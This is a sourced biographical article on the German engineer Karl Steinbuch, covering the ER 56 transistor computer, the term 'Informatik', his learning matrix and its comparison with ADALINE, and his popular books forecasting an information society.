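# Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005): engineer, professor at Karlsruhe and public author

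## From physics in Stuttgart to computers at Standard Elektrik Lorenz, 1917–1958

Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005) was a German physicist and communications engineer. He developed some of West Germany's first transistor computers, built an early learning machine and, from the 1960s, wrote widely read books on machine intelligence and the future. Admirers call him a founder of German computer science. Others dispute this, partly because several of the "firsts" credited to him are inaccurate as stated, and partly because he later moved to the far right.

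### Cybernetics and West German computing in the 1950s

Much of Steinbuch's work belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines under one set of concepts. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. Its basic idea is that what a system does with signals matters more than what it is made of. A thermostat and a warm-blooded animal, for instance, both compare a temperature with a target and act on the difference, so one description of feedback fits both. In *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*, the historian Aumann (2007) describes how researchers analysed the way organisms handle information, while engineers tried to rebuild those functions in hardware. Cybernetics never settled into a discipline, and institutes with the word in their names often had little in common.

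Computers were scarce. By one company's count, West Germany had five large ones in 1954. The Max Planck Institute for Physics in Göttingen was then starting up its own machine, the G2, and in 1956 the American maker Univac opened a computing centre in Frankfurt. The technical university in Karlsruhe had no computer when Steinbuch became a professor there in 1958, according to *Mitbegründer der Informatik* (2017), a press release for his centenary from the university's successor, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Much of the early development took place in industry, including at firms that made telephone equipment.

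### Physics, war service and the doctorate

The fullest chronology of Steinbuch's early career comes from the KIT-Archiv, the Karlsruhe archive that holds his papers. He grew up in Cannstatt, near Stuttgart, and left school at the end of 1935 as an officer candidate. He then spent three months in the Reich Labour Service and two years in compulsory military service. In 1938 he began studying physics at the Technische Hochschule (technical university) in Stuttgart.

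The army called Steinbuch up in 1939 but released him at intervals to continue his studies. He served in France and later in Russia, and ended his service as a first lieutenant commanding a battery. He passed his diploma examination at Stuttgart in 1941 and studied at the University of Berlin in 1942 as an engineering officer. Stuttgart awarded him a doctorate with distinction in 1944, while he was on leave from the front.

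The thesis dealt with the rotation of axially symmetric bodies suspended in viscous fluids. According to its subtitle, it comprised theoretical and experimental studies towards the development of a "special technical device". Aumann gives the full title but does not identify the device.

According to the KIT-Archiv, Steinbuch worked from the beginning of 1944 at the electrical company AEG in Berlin on direction-finding equipment for the navy. He later moved to the torpedo testing station at Eckernförde, on the Baltic coast, where he worked on a "one-man torpedo". Neither the archive nor Aumann connects the unnamed device with this naval work, though a link is possible, since a torpedo is a symmetrical body moving in a fluid. The archive also records that he was on leave from the front in 1944, without explaining how this fits with his work at AEG.

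### From telephone amplifiers to the Quelle system

After the war Steinbuch co-owned a radio shop and then worked as a freelance physicist. In September 1948 he joined the Stuttgart company that became Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL), part of the American group International Telephone & Telegraph (ITT). Most accounts call the company SEL for his whole decade there, although it took that name only at the end, when C. Lorenz and Standard Elektrik merged. Thales's company history dates the merger to 1958.

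He started with amplifiers for carrier-frequency systems, which send many telephone calls down one line by shifting each call to its own band of frequencies. He then moved to electronic switching, which connects one telephone line to another. This was good preparation for computers, which mostly store symbols and combine them by rules. A telephone exchange does the same when it registers the digits a caller dials, keeps track of which lines are busy and uses both to make a connection.

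The job that Steinbuch himself considered his most important at SEL was the "Informatik-System" for Quelle, a large mail-order house, in 1956 and 1957. A business of this kind repeats the same chain of work for every order:

1. A customer's order arrives, listing articles and quantities.
2. Staff compare it with the record of what the warehouse holds.
3. They reduce the recorded stock and enter the sale in the books.
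4. The warehouse packs and dispatches the goods.

According to Aumann, the system automated ordering and dispatch. A report from the period, quoted in the online forum thread *Konrad Zuse and Computer Art (and the ER 56)*, mentions a special-purpose installation for "permanent stock control and bookkeeping in a large mail order house", which is almost certainly the same system. Together, the two descriptions cover the whole process from order to dispatch, but they leave unclear how clerks entered the orders and exactly how the work was divided between the machine and the packers.

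The Quelle system was not a computer in the present sense of the word, and the difference lies in where the instructions are kept. *Der elektronische Rechenautomat ER 56*, by the SEL engineers Basten and Dreyer (1959), describes how operators of ENIAC, the American machine of the mid-1940s, set up each program by plugging cables and setting switches by hand. Arthur Burks, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann then argued for keeping instructions in the same memory as the numbers. A machine built this way can calculate with its own instructions. For example, it can change the address in an instruction each time round a loop, so that the same few steps work through a whole list. To give it a new task, the user loads a new program. SEL built the Quelle system around one firm's paperwork, and KIT, which otherwise celebrates the system, concedes that it was still far from freely programmable.

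### The ER 56

SEL's general-purpose computer was a separate machine, the ER 56. It read its instructions from a working memory made of ferrite cores. These were magnetic rings about two millimetres across, each holding one bit. The memory came in blocks of 200 or 1,000 words and could hold up to 10,000 words of seven decimal digits each. A magnetic drum added 12,000 words of slower storage.

The design was distinctive in how its parts communicated. An electronic crossbar switch, an arrangement familiar from telephone exchanges, could connect any memory block to any working unit: the arithmetic unit, the drum, a tape drive or a printer. According to Basten and Dreyer, the control unit reads the address of the next instruction, waits until the memory block that contains it is free, and fetches it. It adjusts the address in the instruction if the program requires this, then checks that the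 unit and the memory block named in the instruction are both free. If they are, it passes the job to that unit and moves immediately to the next instruction. The machine could therefore print one set of results while it calculated another.

The engineers also designed the ER 56 to detect errors. It stored each decimal digit as five bits, exactly two of which were on, which gave ten valid patterns, one for each digit. If a fault flipped a single bit, the pattern had one or three bits on, and the machine detected that it was invalid. For addition, the machine used a grid wired like a printed addition table, with ten lines for one digit crossing ten lines for the other. To add 5 and 7, the circuit where their lines crossed activated one output for the ten and another for the two units of 12. If a line failed, the same two-bit check caught the faulty result and stopped the calculation within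 that step.

By Basten and Dreyer's figures, adding two 13-digit numbers took 0.3 milliseconds and multiplying them between about 0.6 and 2.3.

Transistors made a machine on this scale practical. Vacuum tubes are large, run hot and burn out. In a 1997 birthday tribute to Steinbuch in the computing-centre newsletter RZ-Mitteilungen, Klaus Biener recalls that ENIAC had some 18,000 tubes and spent two-thirds of its time out of service for faults and maintenance. The ER 56 had more transistors than ENIAC had tubes, but a transistor lasts about as long as a resistor or a capacitor, so SEL's engineers could solder it permanently into the circuit. Basten and Dreyer report that the amplifying elements were therefore no longer the obvious weak point, and the designers now had to worry about solder joints and plug contacts as well.

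Biener and the obituary *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005* (Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen, 2005) both date Steinbuch's push for transistors to 1954. The obituary is by three engineers, two of whom had known him since the 1950s or 1960s. The date was early for a German manufacturer, and the push is probably his strongest claim to credit for the ER 56. Both sources also write that SEL completed the machine under his leadership, which needs some qualification. SEL had a laboratory model on which it tried out programs for its own computing centre, where planning began in early 1958. Steinbuch left for Karlsruhe that year, and the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a computer museum in Paderborn, dates production to 1959 in its catalogue entry *SEL Kernspeichermatrix*. He seems to have set the direction, while others brought the product to market. It sold respectably, with twenty machines installed or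 on order by October 1959, according to the report quoted in *Konrad Zuse and Computer Art (and the ER 56)*.

### Was it Europe's first transistor computer?

Other fully transistorised digital computers in Europe preceded the ER 56, although Biener, Widrow and colleagues, and the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum all call it the first.

| Machine | Where | Date | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester transistor computer | University of Manchester | 1953 | Experimental; kept some tubes |
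| CADET | Harwell, England | 1955 | No tubes |
| Metrovick 950 | Metropolitan-Vickers, England | 1956 | Small series |
| Quelle system | Standard Elektrik, Stuttgart | 1957 | Special-purpose |
| Mailüfterl | Technical university, Vienna | 1958 | Freely programmable |
| ER 56 | SEL, Stuttgart | 1959 | Freely programmable; sold commercially |

CADET, built at Britain's atomic energy laboratory, was running about four years before SEL produced the ER 56. The claim is also wrong if dated from the earlier laboratory model, because CADET and the Metrovick 950 both preceded it.

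SEL was more careful at the time. Its sales brochure of April 1961, *Elektronischer Rechenautomat ER 56*, called the machine only the first *German* fully transistorised universal computer. Even that lead was narrow, since Siemens began delivering its own transistorised machine, the 2002, at about the same time. The brochure made larger claims for the Quelle system of 1957, describing it as the largest commercial data-processing installation anywhere up to then and the first to be fully transistorised. This second claim is narrower and more plausible, because CADET was a research machine and Quelle was using its system for everyday business, but it rests on the manufacturer's word.

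The European claim may have come from conflating the two machines, one of which was early and the other fully programmable. Biener relied largely on Steinbuch's own writings, together with letters and telephone conversations with him, so the tribute is weak evidence of who was first. The obituary is also mistaken in attributing the small memory of an early ER 56 at Karlsruhe to the need to build every bit from separate transistors. Basten and Dreyer describe a working memory made entirely of ferrite cores.

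### The word "Informatik"

In 1957 Steinbuch published an article in the company journal, *SEG-Nachrichten*, titled "Informatik: Automatische Informationsverarbeitung" (automatic information processing). *Informatik* is the German word for computer science, and the article's subtitle also serves as his definition of it. He may not have coined the word alone. Biener, in *RZ-Mitteilungen*, says he coined it with Helmut Gröttrup, a rocket engineer who had worked at Peenemünde and then in the Soviet Union before joining the Stuttgart firm. Some accounts credit Gröttrup alone, and Widrow and colleagues credit Steinbuch alone.

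For several years "Informatik" was closer to a brand than to the name of a science. SEL sold "Informatik systems" and had an "Informatikwerk" (Informatik works) in Stuttgart. The works is named on the cover of SEL's brochure *Elektronischer Rechenautomat mit Transistoren* (1960). In 1962 the French engineer Philippe Dreyfus introduced *informatique*, from *information* and *automatique*, and the French word soon came to stand for the whole field.

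German universities did not need a name for the subject until the late 1960s. According to KIT, the term Steinbuch had coined then prevailed. Other accounts treat the German name as an adaptation of the French one, which is plausible because *informatique* was by then in general use in France and already had the broader meaning. The two explanations are compatible. Steinbuch used the word in print five years before Dreyfus, but the 1957 article does not show that the people who named the discipline took it from him.

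### Patents and the move to Karlsruhe

Sources differ on the number of Steinbuch's patents, partly because some count applications and others count patents. The KIT-Archiv mentions "several dozen" applications from his years in industry, including one for the learning matrix, the circuit he later developed at Karlsruhe. KIT gives more than seventy patented technologies, Biener 80 applications, and Widrow and colleagues 80 patents held. The lower figure may cover only his decade at SEL, and the higher ones his whole career.

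His work at SEL had made Steinbuch well known among communications engineers, and by 1957 the university in Karlsruhe had shortlisted him for a chair in telecommunications. Aumann notes that the university wanted someone with a strongly practical background. It appointed Steinbuch in 1958.

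## The Karlsruhe institute and the learning matrix

### From telecommunications to information processing

Steinbuch had the practical background for the Karlsruhe chair, and the appointment file, which Aumann quotes, shows that the reviewers had no doubts about his scholarship either. The dean of mechanical engineering ranked him among the leading developers of German telecommunications technology. Richard Feldtkeller, a well-known communications engineer, vouched for his ability to teach and do research.

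After his appointment, Steinbuch shifted the chair's focus from telephony towards machines that process information, particularly those that recognise written characters. By 1960 his institute had an independent research group for automatic pattern recognition. According to the history published by ITIV, the institute's present-day successor, the staff first worked in the attic of the electrical engineering building and in two flats, then moved into a new building in 1962.

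By 1970 Steinbuch employed 27 research staff in two groups. One worked on character recognition, image analysis and adaptive systems, which adjust their behaviour to experience. The other studied error detection in digital circuits, the simulation of digital structures and methods for inverting matrices. Steinbuch supervised 29 doctorates during the 1960s.

The West German defence ministry paid for nearly all the work on pattern recognition and adaptive systems, through a programme run by the Fraunhofer Society, an applied-research organisation. The military mainly wanted to analyse aerial photographs automatically, and the group concentrated on that from 1966. It developed a scanning system that reduced pictures of the ground to simpler objects, so that an ordinary computer could analyse them fairly quickly. In 1967 a local newspaper reported that defence budget cuts were endangering the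 research, and that Steinbuch had warned that abandoning it would harm German industry. Secrecy rules attached to the funding also limited what the group could share. In September 1971 the image-processing group separated from the institute, whose work was by then shifting towards the theory of switching systems.

Karlsruhe founded Germany's first institute of informatics in 1969, but Steinbuch did not join it. KIT explains that computer science at German universities was clearly emphasizing software, while he stood for hardware. This explains only part of his absence, since his own staff were by then mostly simulating learning systems on general-purpose computers. KIT also mentions unspecified personal reasons and quotes its archivist, Klaus Nippert, as saying that Steinbuch was often unusually blunt and that diplomacy was not his strength.

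### The 1959 lecture on learning automata

Steinbuch set out his main research interest in a lecture at Karlsruhe in June 1959. He argued that the chief difficulty in developing automata was writing programs for them. Programming had become routine for numerical work, but for some other tasks nobody had even a working hypothesis. One of his examples was manipulating logical relations to find new mathematical laws. Another was machine translation, where the computer has to combine words into meaningful, grammatical text. Even a fluent translator cannot list all the rules they follow, the way a programmer can list the steps of long division.

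Steinbuch proposed a machine that would find the necessary steps itself. It would first try out possible actions in an internal model of the outside world, then carry out only the action for which the model predicted the desired result. Its behaviour would change as it gained experience.

Steinbuch saw memory as the main constraint on learning automata. Computers in 1959 could not store a model of a complicated environment, so the automata would work only where fairly simple models were enough. He regarded storage capacity as the brain's greatest advantage over computers, but expected it to be temporary because computer memories were growing quickly.

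Kazmierczak and Steinbuch argued in *Adaptive Systems in Pattern Recognition* (1963) that human vision outperforms machines mainly because it can adapt and abstract, and that a machine would need both abilities to recognise complex patterns.

### How the learning matrix works

The learning matrix (*Lernmatrix*) was Steinbuch's first attempt to build a learning machine, and it was much simpler than the one in his lecture. It stored links between an object's features and its meaning, but did not plan or try out actions. Steinbuch presented it in 1961 in the new journal *Kybernetik* and compared it with Pavlov's conditioned reflex, in which a dog that has often heard a bell at feeding time begins to salivate at the bell alone.

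The circuit is a grid. The lines running in one direction represent features, such as whether a particular spot on a page is dark. The lines crossing them represent meanings, such as the letter A. In the learning phase, the operator presents a set of features with the correct meaning, and the circuit strengthens the connections where the active lines cross. In the second phase, which Steinbuch called the *Kannphase* ("knowing phase"), the matrix uses these connections to recall what it has learned. Steinbuch and Piske explain in *Learning Matrices and Their Applications* (1963) that recall works in both directions. The matrix can select the meaning that best fits a set of features, or return the features associated with a given meaning.

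Here is a small example with four features, where 1 means that a feature is present and 0 that it is absent. The operator trains the pattern 1100 as meaning A and the pattern 0111 as meaning B. The matrix stores a link wherever a feature is 1:

| Meaning | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | link | link | – | – |
| B | – | link | link | link |

If the operator activates B, the matrix reads out its row, 0111. In the other direction, each meaning scores a point for every active feature linked to it. The pattern 1100 therefore scores 2 for A and 1 for B, and the matrix correctly selects A. If a smudge turns on the third feature, the input becomes 1110. A still scores 2, for the first and second features, but B now also scores 2, for the second and third, so the matrix cannot select one over the other.

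The tie occurs because the matrix ignores absent features. Feature 4 is missing from both the input and A, which ought to count in A's favour. One remedy is to give every feature a second line that is active when the feature is absent. A then has links to "1 present", "2 present", "3 absent" and "4 absent", and matches the input 1110 on three of them. B still matches on only two, so A wins.

With paired lines, a meaning's score is the number of features minus the number of mismatches, so the matrix selects the trained pattern that differs from the input in the fewest features. That pattern is also the most probable source of the input if every feature has the same independent chance of being wrong and that chance is below one half. If the chance is 10 per cent, A produces the input 1110 with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7.3 per cent, and B produces it with a probability of 0.1² ×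 0.9², or about 0.8 per cent.

Steinbuch and Piske call the selection step "maximum likelihood decoding", which is the same principle. They do not specify in their summary of the circuit whether each feature had paired lines, so the second version of the example illustrates the principle but may not match their wiring.

In their binary matrix, the strength of a connection reflected how often a feature and a meaning had occurred together. If an operator trained it on ten handwritten versions of the letter A, the strokes common to all ten would have the strongest links. A non-binary version handled analogue signals and could tolerate some systematic distortions, such as a shift in the whole set of features.

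A machine from 1969 demonstrates the principle. *Lernmatrix*, a catalogue entry from the Center for Art and Media (ZKM) in Karlsruhe, describes an input module that uses photocells to read the five vowels in upper and lower case. A second module contains a matrix of 200 relays that learns the letters and later recognises them, even when they differ slightly from the ones it learned. The entry calls the system "self-learning", which overstates its independence, since each letter has to be given a meaning during training.

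A single matrix learned only the associations that someone presented to it. To go further, Steinbuch connected two or more matrices into an "autonomous learning-matrix dipole", which was meant to adapt to its surroundings according to a given scale of values. This design was closer to the 1959 lecture because it could include internal models. He also expected automata to improve by "mutation and selection" of their programs and to develop functions that their designers had never thought of.

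### Why SEL withdrew

Steinbuch had started work on the problem at SEL and remained a paid consultant to the company after he left. SEL hoped for exclusive patent rights and a circuit it could mass-produce. Steinbuch wanted funding, legal help with patents and a large company's facilities for building an industrial prototype.

In a letter to an SEL director in August 1960, Steinbuch described the learning matrix as "a magic wand for learning processes". He admitted that he could point to hardly any immediate application, but he felt certain it would open up entirely new fields. He suggested that SEL could gain a lasting lead over its competitors for a modest outlay. A year later he asked the company to take over the whole project and set up a small laboratory for learning automata and character recognition, with no deadlines.

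SEL ended its active support in November 1961. Its management had decided to restrict long-term development and saw no prospect of success within its much shorter planning periods. This was a reasonable decision, since Steinbuch could not name a product. The company continued to help with his patents, and he obtained one for the learning matrix in 1965. He also tried to interest other firms, but none took up the development.

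By about 1970 his institute had stopped trying to build learning matrices for practical use. In 1968 and 1969 it developed an adaptive industrial controller designed to keep a system stable by classifying incoming measurements and choosing suitable responses. The staff modelled the training process on the learning matrix but simulated both the trainer and the classifier on a digital computer. This let them change the design by editing a program instead of rebuilding a circuit.

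### The comparison with ADALINE

Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford University, and Marcian Hoff published a different learning classifier, ADALINE, in 1960. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and gives one of two answers depending on whether the total is positive or negative. During training it compares the total with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

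Widrow heard of the learning matrix soon after its publication. According to Widrow and colleagues, he was intrigued by its "radically different approach" and invited Steinbuch to Stanford in 1964 to compare the two designs. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists their joint study as a technical report from December 1964 and a journal article from October 1965, "A Critical Comparison of Two Kinds of Adaptive Classification Networks".

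The two designs differ more in how they learn than in how they classify, since both add up weighted evidence from the inputs. Suppose that A is now 1100 and B is 1110. A learning matrix that stores only present features gives the input 1100 two points for both A and B, even though it was trained on that pattern. Repeating the training does not help, because it strengthens all the links equally. An ADALINE trained to answer +1 for A and −1 for B makes errors at first, and correcting them gradually pushes the third feature's weight below zero until the ADALINE can tell the two patterns apart.

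Paired lines would also solve this case for the learning matrix. But the matrix still cannot learn from its mistakes, which matters when the examples of one meaning vary widely or overlap with those of another. Its advantage is speed, since it can store a new association in a single step, while an ADALINE usually has to go through its training examples many times.

### A neglected pioneer or a crude model of the brain?

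Wolfgang Hilberg, an electrical engineer, argued in 1995 that Steinbuch was an unjustly forgotten pioneer of artificial neural systems. He considered the learning matrix a usable electronic system for parallel processing, technically at least equal to early American neural networks. Heinz Zemanek, a computer pioneer from Vienna, acknowledged in 1977 that the matrix had not delivered what he and others had hoped for. But he thought the Karlsruhe school's contribution to character recognition and adaptive systems would have been inconceivable without Steinbuch's work on the matrix.

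Friedrich L. Bauer, a mathematician and another pioneer of German computer science, dismissed the learning matrix as "utter humbug" and crudely mechanistic in a 2006 interview with Aumann. He said that Steinbuch had always tried to understand the brain with wholly inadequate models. The biologist Bernhard Hassenstein granted that the matrix contained a new idea but denied that it could model memory or intelligence.

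These judgements conflict less than they appear to, because Bauer and Hassenstein were mainly criticising the matrix as an account of the brain, while Hilberg and Zemanek were defending it as engineering.

Steinbuch has a good claim to priority in associative memory, which retrieves a stored item from a related or incomplete pattern instead of from an address. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) lists his 1961 article as the earliest work on associative memory in electronics and computer science. He did not, however, design the first trainable pattern recogniser. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1964), in *On a Class of Perceptrons*, date the perceptron, a learning machine proposed by Frank Rosenblatt's group in the United States, to 1957. ADALINE also appeared in print before the learning matrix.

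Aumann found that industry never adopted the learning matrix. This is hard to reconcile with Biener's tribute in RZ-Mitteilungen, where he writes, without offering evidence, that the invention made possible automatic translation and modern copying and fax technology, among other things. By 1971 Steinbuch himself had become more cautious, and claimed little more for the matrix than that it was an early attempt. He conceded that the hopes of the 1950s for machine intelligence remained unfulfilled, but still saw no reason to expect an insurmountable obstacle.

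The critics are largely right about the biology. Aumann finds that Steinbuch had not studied physiology in any depth and modelled mental functions as he imagined them. Steinbuch's assistant Helmar Frank reasonably argued that they wanted to replace people in certain mental tasks by the simplest technical means, not to copy organisms as exactly as possible. But Frank and Steinbuch also used the matrix as a model of human perception, and Frank later applied it in psychology and educational research. Aumann objects that a circuit with so little basis in biology could not confirm theories about the mind.

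In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), McAlister, Robins and Szymanski describe the learning matrix as a table with a separate row for each stored item. The items therefore cannot interfere with one another, and recall from meaning to features is perfect. However, something outside the network has to assign each item to its row, which McAlister and colleagues consider biologically implausible. The matrix also cannot discover by itself that several items are similar and form a common prototype from them. It can average different examples of a letter, as Steinbuch and Piske's frequency-based connections did, but only if the operator has already given them the same meaning.

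Steinbuch's influence on later research is the hardest point to settle, but he clearly helped to create a research community in West Germany. In July 1960 he held a small colloquium on the learning matrix for his staff and a few guests from IBM and SEL, which grew into a regular series of *Lerntagungen* (conferences on learning). In 1965 a Fraunhofer institute decided to move from Tübingen to Karlsruhe, partly in the hope of working with him. The institute's colloquia on pattern recognition, which began in 1970, later merged into the congresses of the German pattern recognition association, founded in 1976. Steinbuch's students included Reiner Hartenstein, who co-wrote the obituary, and Hasso Plattner, who later co-founded the software company SAP.

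Outside this circle the matrix had less effect. When neural networks became popular again in the mid-1980s, Aumann writes, German researchers took their ideas from the United States and did not refer to Steinbuch. Hilberg blamed computer scientists who read only English-language literature, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because both the article with Piske and the comparison with Widrow appeared in English in a leading American journal. No commercial product was based on the matrix, and universities did not teach it. Steinbuch also guarded it closely. Researchers in Jena and Dresden, in East Germany, took a strong interest, but when colleagues at a conference in East Berlin asked one of his staff about the matrix in 1962, the staff member would say only what was already in print. Steinbuch then asked SEL's patent lawyer to look into his rights if East Germans used it.

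Later research on associative memory did use similar ideas. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* notes that the learning matrix resembles two later designs, a binary network by David Willshaw and colleagues (1969) and Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory (1972). The resemblance does not prove that either design derived from Steinbuch's. Widrow and colleagues write that later developments based on the learning matrix suggest Steinbuch's vision was correct, but the only evidence they cite is work by their co-author Robert Hecht-Nielsen.

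Specialists still cite Steinbuch. *Energy-Efficient Information Representation in MNIST Classification Using Biologically Inspired Learning* (2026) credits him with introducing the associative network and uses a two-layer version to classify handwritten digits. Much like the learning matrix, the network learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Automatic character recognition was also the first application Steinbuch listed in his 1961 article.

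## Books and forecasts on machine intelligence and society

### From engineer to bestselling author

In 1961, the year he presented the learning matrix, Steinbuch published *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Man"), a book on human and machine intelligence for general readers. It became a bestseller and drew both praise and attacks. Heinz Zemanek, whom Aumann quotes, thought this response gave Steinbuch a mission and a popularity very unusual for a professor of engineering. In Zemanek's view, Steinbuch wanted to expose the contradiction that West Germans relied on technology for their comfort while the humanities, the media and much of the educated public rejected it and considered ignorance of mathematics and physics normal.

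The timing helped Steinbuch's books. As Hessler explains in *Die Ersetzung des Menschen* (2015), West Germans argued intensely about automation in the 1950s and 1960s, including about the place of human beings beside machines. Steinbuch had built computers and could explain them to laypeople.

Steinbuch kept revising *Automat und Mensch*, and the second edition (Steinbuch, 1963) had 392 pages, about 140 more than the first. Widrow and colleagues call it the world's first monograph on neural networks, which is an overstatement for a popular book about cybernetics in general. A paperback of his next success, *Die informierte Gesellschaft* (Steinbuch, 1969), carried the note "31st to 40th thousand". Widrow and colleagues also report that *Falsch programmiert* (1968) and *Programm 2000* (1970) stayed on the bestseller list of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* for several months.

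Steinbuch also lectured constantly and appeared on radio and television. The KIT-Archiv's entry for his television scripts (1971) describes a 13-part series, "Mensch – Technik – Zukunft" ("Man, Technology, Future"), with Steinbuch in every episode. Its topics ranged from energy and town planning to the control of technology, and its guests included the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. His research suffered, and the historian Seefried writes in *Zukünfte* (2015), a study of futures research, that Steinbuch lost touch with his field in the mid-1960s, although his staff continued to win contracts.

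### The argument of "Automat und Mensch"

Steinbuch's central claim was that science can explain the human mind completely. His argument, as Aumann quotes it, has four steps:

1. The mental functions we observe consist of taking in, processing, storing and giving out information.
2. Nobody has shown that explaining them requires anything beyond physics, and it is not even likely. We can therefore analyse thinking as rationally as we analyse metabolism or the movement of muscles.
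3. Machines already perform some functions that people until recently considered a monopoly of living things, and of humans in particular.
4. Building a technical system as large and complex as the human nervous system is therefore a question of effort and not of principle.

Steinbuch condensed this into a "thesis of cybernetics", according to which the arrangement and physical interaction of an organism's parts can in principle fully explain its life and mental processes. He included feelings and sensations, since he held that every subjective experience corresponds to a state of the organism that physics can describe. He called this view of human beings "cybernetic anthropology" and put the term in the subtitle of the fourth edition of *Automat und Mensch* (1971).

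The first and fourth steps of the argument are weak. The first covers only what an observer can see, so it leaves out what an experience is like for the person who has it. Steinbuch's claim about corresponding physical states does not solve this problem, because a doctor might know exactly which brain state goes with each kind of pain and still be unable to say why it hurts. The fourth step presents a scientific problem as an engineering one. With enough money, engineers can build a system with as many components as the brain, but they still need to know how to connect them.

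Steinbuch wrote that computers and brains had no notable similarities in substance, structure or essential functional properties, and shared only the ability to do things one could call "mental". He insisted that his view did not belittle human beings, because the brain's performance, reliability and efficiency were beyond anything an engineer could achieve. That last claim is compatible with his fourth step only if he meant the engineers of his own time.

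It is uncertain whether he included this qualification from the start. Aumann cites page 258 for the comparison of brains and computers, but according to a 1962 review of *Automat und Mensch*, the first edition had only 253 pages. That passage must come from a later edition, and Aumann's other quotations may too.

### Taube's charge of circularity

Mortimer Taube, an American specialist in information retrieval, attacked the whole field in a book that appeared in German in 1966. He accused researchers who compared humans with machines of circular reasoning, because they "discovered" what they had already assumed. Aumann thinks the charge applies to Steinbuch. For example, Steinbuch assumed that living things learn by linking signals that occur together, and he built the learning matrix, a circuit that learns by linking such signals. Using the circuit as evidence that brains work this way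 would only repeat his assumption.

This rules out using the machine as evidence about the brain, but it leaves most of Steinbuch's argument intact. His second step relies on the lack of evidence for anything non-physical in the mind, not on machines. Even the third step has a use that is not circular. If someone claims that only a non-physical mind can recognise a handwritten letter, one machine that does so refutes the claim, however differently it works from a brain. The test is fair because the machine could have failed.

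With his own qualification, Steinbuch in effect conceded Taube's point, since a machine that resembles the brain only in performance cannot show how the brain produces that performance. But he did not always respect this limit in his popular writing, where he used the learning-matrix dipole, a pair of connected matrices, to explain how the brain works.

### Machines that surpass their makers

Critics at the time often objected that a machine can only do what its programmer has put into it. Steinbuch answered in *Falsch programmiert* that the same is true of people. He saw only a superficial difference between programming an automaton for skilled work and training an apprentice. He added that humans would not be intelligent either if intelligence had to arise without any communication with the outside world. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing a machine has been taught can count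 as intelligence. It is weaker as a defence of the computers of 1968, because an apprentice can usually handle cases the master never mentioned, and most programs could not.

In a 1962 article in an engineering journal, Steinbuch wrote that he expected automata to develop functions their designers had never thought of. He compared the mutation and selection of programs with the evolution of mental abilities in organisms.

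Steinbuch took a more sober tone in a 1971 paper on machine intelligence and character recognition. The paper probably began as a talk to German scientists and physicians in Düsseldorf in October 1970, since the KIT-Archiv lists the talk under almost the same title among his manuscripts from 1970 and 1971. He admitted disappointments but thought that sufficiently large general-purpose computers would be able to handle difficult recognition problems, such as diagnosis from X-rays. Until such computers existed, he considered experiments in automatic problem-solving to be of purely theoretical interest. He argued that they were still worth doing, partly because they prepared people for computers that might one day be "more intelligent" than humans.

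In the passages that Aumann quotes, Steinbuch treats this prospect as a likely technical development that people should get used to, rather than as a danger or a promise. He does not ask there what goals such machines would have or who would control them. He did hope that computers would extend human reasoning to problems traditionally considered irrational, and called the computer a "catalyst of enlightenment". He feared technical progress that nobody directed, and gave nuclear weapons as an example.

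### Information banks and the informed society

*Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society", 1966) combined a history of communications technology with a forecast. Its best-known idea is the "information bank". As Seefried describes it, it would collect data from large computer stores, statistical offices and similar sources. It would mainly serve governments and administrators, but citizens could also consult it over the telephone network, and it would eventually replace the encyclopedia.

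Steinbuch expected "teaching machines" to use the same lines. They would divide a subject into small steps, send these to the pupil and test him or her on each one with multiple-choice questions. In elementary schools they would take over part of the teacher's job. Seefried objects that this reduces knowledge to right and wrong answers. Her criticism is fair for subjects such as history or literature, but less so for arithmetic or vocabulary.

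KIT compares the information banks to internet search engines. With both, a person at home sends a question down a line and receives an answer. But institutions would have filled Steinbuch's banks with data, whereas a search engine mostly indexes what millions of people and organisations have published themselves.

### The attack on the "Hinterwelt"

After writing about technology, Steinbuch wrote about its opponents in *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed"). West Germany was lagging behind the United States in technology, and its education system was in poor shape. Steinbuch blamed "wrongly programmed intelligence" rather than a lack of diligence or intelligence.

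Steinbuch blamed what he called the *Hinterwelt*, roughly "the world behind", a word he took from Friedrich Nietzsche according to the website vordenker (2016). He meant a tradition of German thought, rooted in Romanticism and political reaction, that looked for truth beyond the real world. According to Günther Heyder's 1968 review, *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft?*, Steinbuch charged that the Hinterwelt led people to waste their abilities on another world, stopped society from thinking seriously about its future, and kept out rival ideas through its hold on education, publishing and appointments.

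Steinbuch even held this tradition partly responsible for Nazism. He argued that by separating mind from body, it had also separated morality from conduct, so that harmless family men could sign deportation orders as calmly as delivery notes. He called the professors who had prepared the ground for this "lectern murderers". The accusation had some force in a country where many academics had served the regime and kept their posts. But it is far too simple as an explanation, because technical training offered no protection either. Many engineers had worked for the Nazi state, and Steinbuch himself had helped develop weapons for its navy.

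His remedy was an education based on logic, semantics and cybernetics, to prepare people for situations that nobody could foresee. He conceded that rationalism could not comfort anyone or replace religious faith.

Heyder called Steinbuch a courageous cybernetician who had charted the course more or less correctly, and recommended the book to anyone dissatisfied with the ideas of past centuries. But he mostly quoted Steinbuch and agreed with him, and never asked whether the Hinterwelt was as powerful or uniform as Steinbuch claimed. Seefried is much more critical. She finds that Steinbuch's fixation on technology had almost become an ideology, even though he presented rationality as the opposite of ideology.

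### The case for planning

Steinbuch argued that innovations were following one another ever faster because a growing share of people worked in research and development and because computers made their work more efficient. He compared technical progress to a vehicle racing forwards at increasing speed, so far without any control. He concluded that society had to plan further ahead and steer technical progress.

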